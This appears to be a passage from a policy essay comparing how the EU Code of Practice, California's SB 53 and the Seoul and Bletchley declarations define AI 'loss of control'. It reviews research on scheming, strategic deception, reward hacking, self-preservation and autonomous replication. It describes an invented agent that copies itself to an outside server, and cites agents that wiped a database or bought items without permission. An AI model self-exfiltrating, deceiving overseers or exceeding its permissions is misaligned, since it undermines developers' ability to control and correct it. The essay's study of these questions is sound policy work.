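| EU Code of Practice | Self-exfiltration | The same | Report within five days of learning of it |
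| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Only if mass harm was a foreseeable and material risk | The same test, with more evidence | Manage the risk under its published framework |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | No | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Report within 15 days if it qualifies |

### Whose control, and what kind of test?

Much of this disagreement comes from three questions that the texts leave open, and one of them is whose control counts. California protects the control of the "frontier developer or user", who can want opposite things. If a customer tells a model to ignore its developer's restrictions and it does, it evades the developer's control but remains under the customer's. The EU Code refers simply to "humans". The *International AI Safety Report* counts a loss of control only when a system is outside anyone's control, so a stolen model that served the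 thief wouldn't qualify, even though its developer had lost control of it.

The texts also test for different things. Seoul's "capability or propensity" would cover a model before anything had gone wrong, whereas California's incident categories require an event. Of the three, an event is the easiest to prove but the least useful for prevention. Suppose the agent had worked for 10,000 nights and copied itself on one of them. Under an event test, only that night matters. Under a capability test, the model was a concern from the start. Under a propensity test, someone must decide whether once in 10,000 nights is a tendency, and none of the texts sets a threshold.

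It is also unclear whether "evading" implies intent. In ordinary English it often does, since people who underpay tax by mistake aren't usually called tax evaders. On that reading, the agent that followed a mistyped backup instruction did not evade control, although its copy was just as far beyond the developer's reach. The deception clause requires a purpose, because the model must deceive "to subvert" controls. The clause on evading control has no similar wording, which is some reason to think the effect is enough without intent.

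That reading is also more practical, because a court would struggle to establish what an AI system intended, and scientists can't do it reliably either. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with the ape language studies of the 1970s, and warn against attributing human-like strategy to these systems without rigorous controls. If a reporting duty began only after someone had proved intent, it would rarely begin in time.

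### Two attempts to repair the concept

Scholars have criticised the term "loss of control" for much the same reasons. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* collects uses of it that differ on whether the loss is sudden or gradual, whether anyone intended it, and whether the AI system resists people or people stop supervising it. It also records a dispute about whether losing control is a harm in itself or only a hazard that may lead to one. California's injury requirement treats it as a hazard. The EU Code's reporting rule gives regulators the information before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't settle the question.

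Stix and colleagues want to narrow the term. They worry that an unclear definition will lead people to cry wolf over minor failures and make everyone else sceptical of serious ones. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain.
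- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

They put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they took from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. They don't count deviation as loss of control. Their examples of deviation include a coding agent that wiped a company's database against instructions and a shopping agent that bought something without asking. The invented case would also be a deviation.

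The EU Code's phrase about losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model would, read literally, cover the wiped database. Stix and colleagues argue convincingly that it shouldn't, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. But California's law already refers to a loss of control that injures a single person, which would usually fall far below the boundary these researchers draw.

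The boundary is also less certain than the figure suggests. Half of the 12 damage estimates came from the researchers' own rough calculations. They plotted severity against persistence (how hard the harm is to stop) but used the same estimate for both, so the graph can't show an event that is terrible but quickly over. The least costly scenario came to about $30 billion, perhaps because people who write such scenarios choose dramatic ones, so the absence of smaller events is only weak evidence that they fall outside the concept. Stix and colleagues call some deviations possible "canaries in the coal mine".

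Their practical proposals don't depend on the boundary. They recommend examining where a company uses an AI system, which tools and resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do, then limiting its access and permissions to what the task requires. In the invented case, a regulator could ask why a maintenance agent was able to reach an outside server, a factual question that can be answered without knowing the agent's goal.

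In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise writers for rarely explaining what control is before describing its loss. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, or to "set and get goals". Someone in control must be able to change those goals, notice what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They also need enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and the people or systems working for them must pursue compatible goals.

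On this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can examine have lost some control over their work, though no AI system controls them. Control also comes in degrees, so Chin and colleagues insist on asking who has it and at what level. The developer in the invented case did not notice the copy, so it lost control of one agent for one night, but it could still intervene and kept control of its business.

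This would be far too broad as a legal definition. According to the paper, such losses of control have existed for a long time, and its examples of AI systems working against their owners' goals include an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. A duty to report every such case would give regulators more reports than they could handle. The paper is more useful to people drafting laws as a reminder to specify whose control matters, which neither summit text does.

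### How strong is the evidence?

Precise legal wording is easier to justify when scientists know which behaviour is dangerous. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how good that knowledge is in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They selected 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would apply outside the laboratory, and they settled disagreements by majority vote.

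Results that seriously failed on any of these points were rated "speculative". Those that mostly needed caution were rated "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on their direction, and those that were mostly sound were rated "highly" plausible or implausible.

| Property | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Agency, meaning the ability to act independently towards goals | Weakly plausible |
| Learning an unintended goal in training | Weakly plausible |
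| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in how training scores a model | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances | Weakly implausible |

Autonomous replication, the behaviour in the invented case, was named explicitly by ministers in Seoul, but it therefore has some of the least settled evidence. One study found evidence of it and another of similar quality found evidence against it. The scoring rules label such a conflict "speculative", so the label doesn't mean the research was poor. Neither study tested the whole process under realistic conditions.

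Strategic deception had the broadest support, from six of its seven ratings. The main doubt is whether it appears in ordinary use, because experimenters usually prompted or strongly guided the models. California's exception for evaluations reflects the same doubt, but it also means that the incident reports will leave out evaluations, where researchers have found most of their evidence.

Uuk and colleagues stress that "weakly plausible" describes the evidence and isn't a probability. A risk can be serious even if the evidence for it is weak, particularly when nobody could responsibly run the decisive experiment. Their review is limited because they chose influential studies, which probably favours striking results. They would have rated nearly every property speculative under stricter scoring, and agency and deception highly plausible under more generous scoring. They also left out gradual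 loss of control and covered no models from after mid-2025.

That last limit matters most. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. This is compatible with the review's finding, because the review grades published studies of older models while the institute's report describes a trend in newer ones. For lawmakers, the recent trend is more useful for judging how urgent the problem is, and the review is more useful for judging how confidently a law can single out one behaviour.

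The review recommends incident reporting as a way to improve the evidence, but California's injury requirement makes this harder. In the invented case, the night when no one was hurt would have provided valuable information about a disputed behaviour in real use, but the state would probably never receive it.

### The case for vague wording

Vague wording made broad agreement possible. The 28 governments at Bletchley had different legal systems and could hardly have agreed on a definition that scholars still dispute, and the Declaration allowed for different national approaches. China endorsed the Bletchley wording but not the more specific Seoul text, though its reasons are unknown.

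Open wording also leaves room for new evidence. The Bletchley governments admitted that the capabilities of frontier models were "not fully understood". A 2023 definition limited to a model moving its weights to another computer would have missed an agent that starts a second agent without moving any weights. The EU Code addresses the same concern. In the version reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories accept that the Code should be interpreted according to its purpose so that it remains "future-proof". They also recognise the precautionary principle where poor data prevent a complete assessment.

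These arguments are strong for a declaration but much weaker for a legal duty with a penalty. A company that may have to pay $1 million needs to know in advance what it must report. Vague terms also tend to favour whoever applies them first, which for incident reports is the developer. If two companies had the same harmless incident, only the more scrupulous one might report it, so regulators would receive the most reports from the companies that needed the least attention.

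A law can use both broad and narrow wording if each serves a different purpose. The EU Code describes loss of control broadly for the risks that companies must consider in advance, and defines self-exfiltration narrowly for the events they must report. The narrow definition depends on whether the model's weights left secure storage and who moved them. An engineer can establish that from the records without deciding what control means or what the agent intended. The Code also makes honest reporting easier, because its signatories recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".
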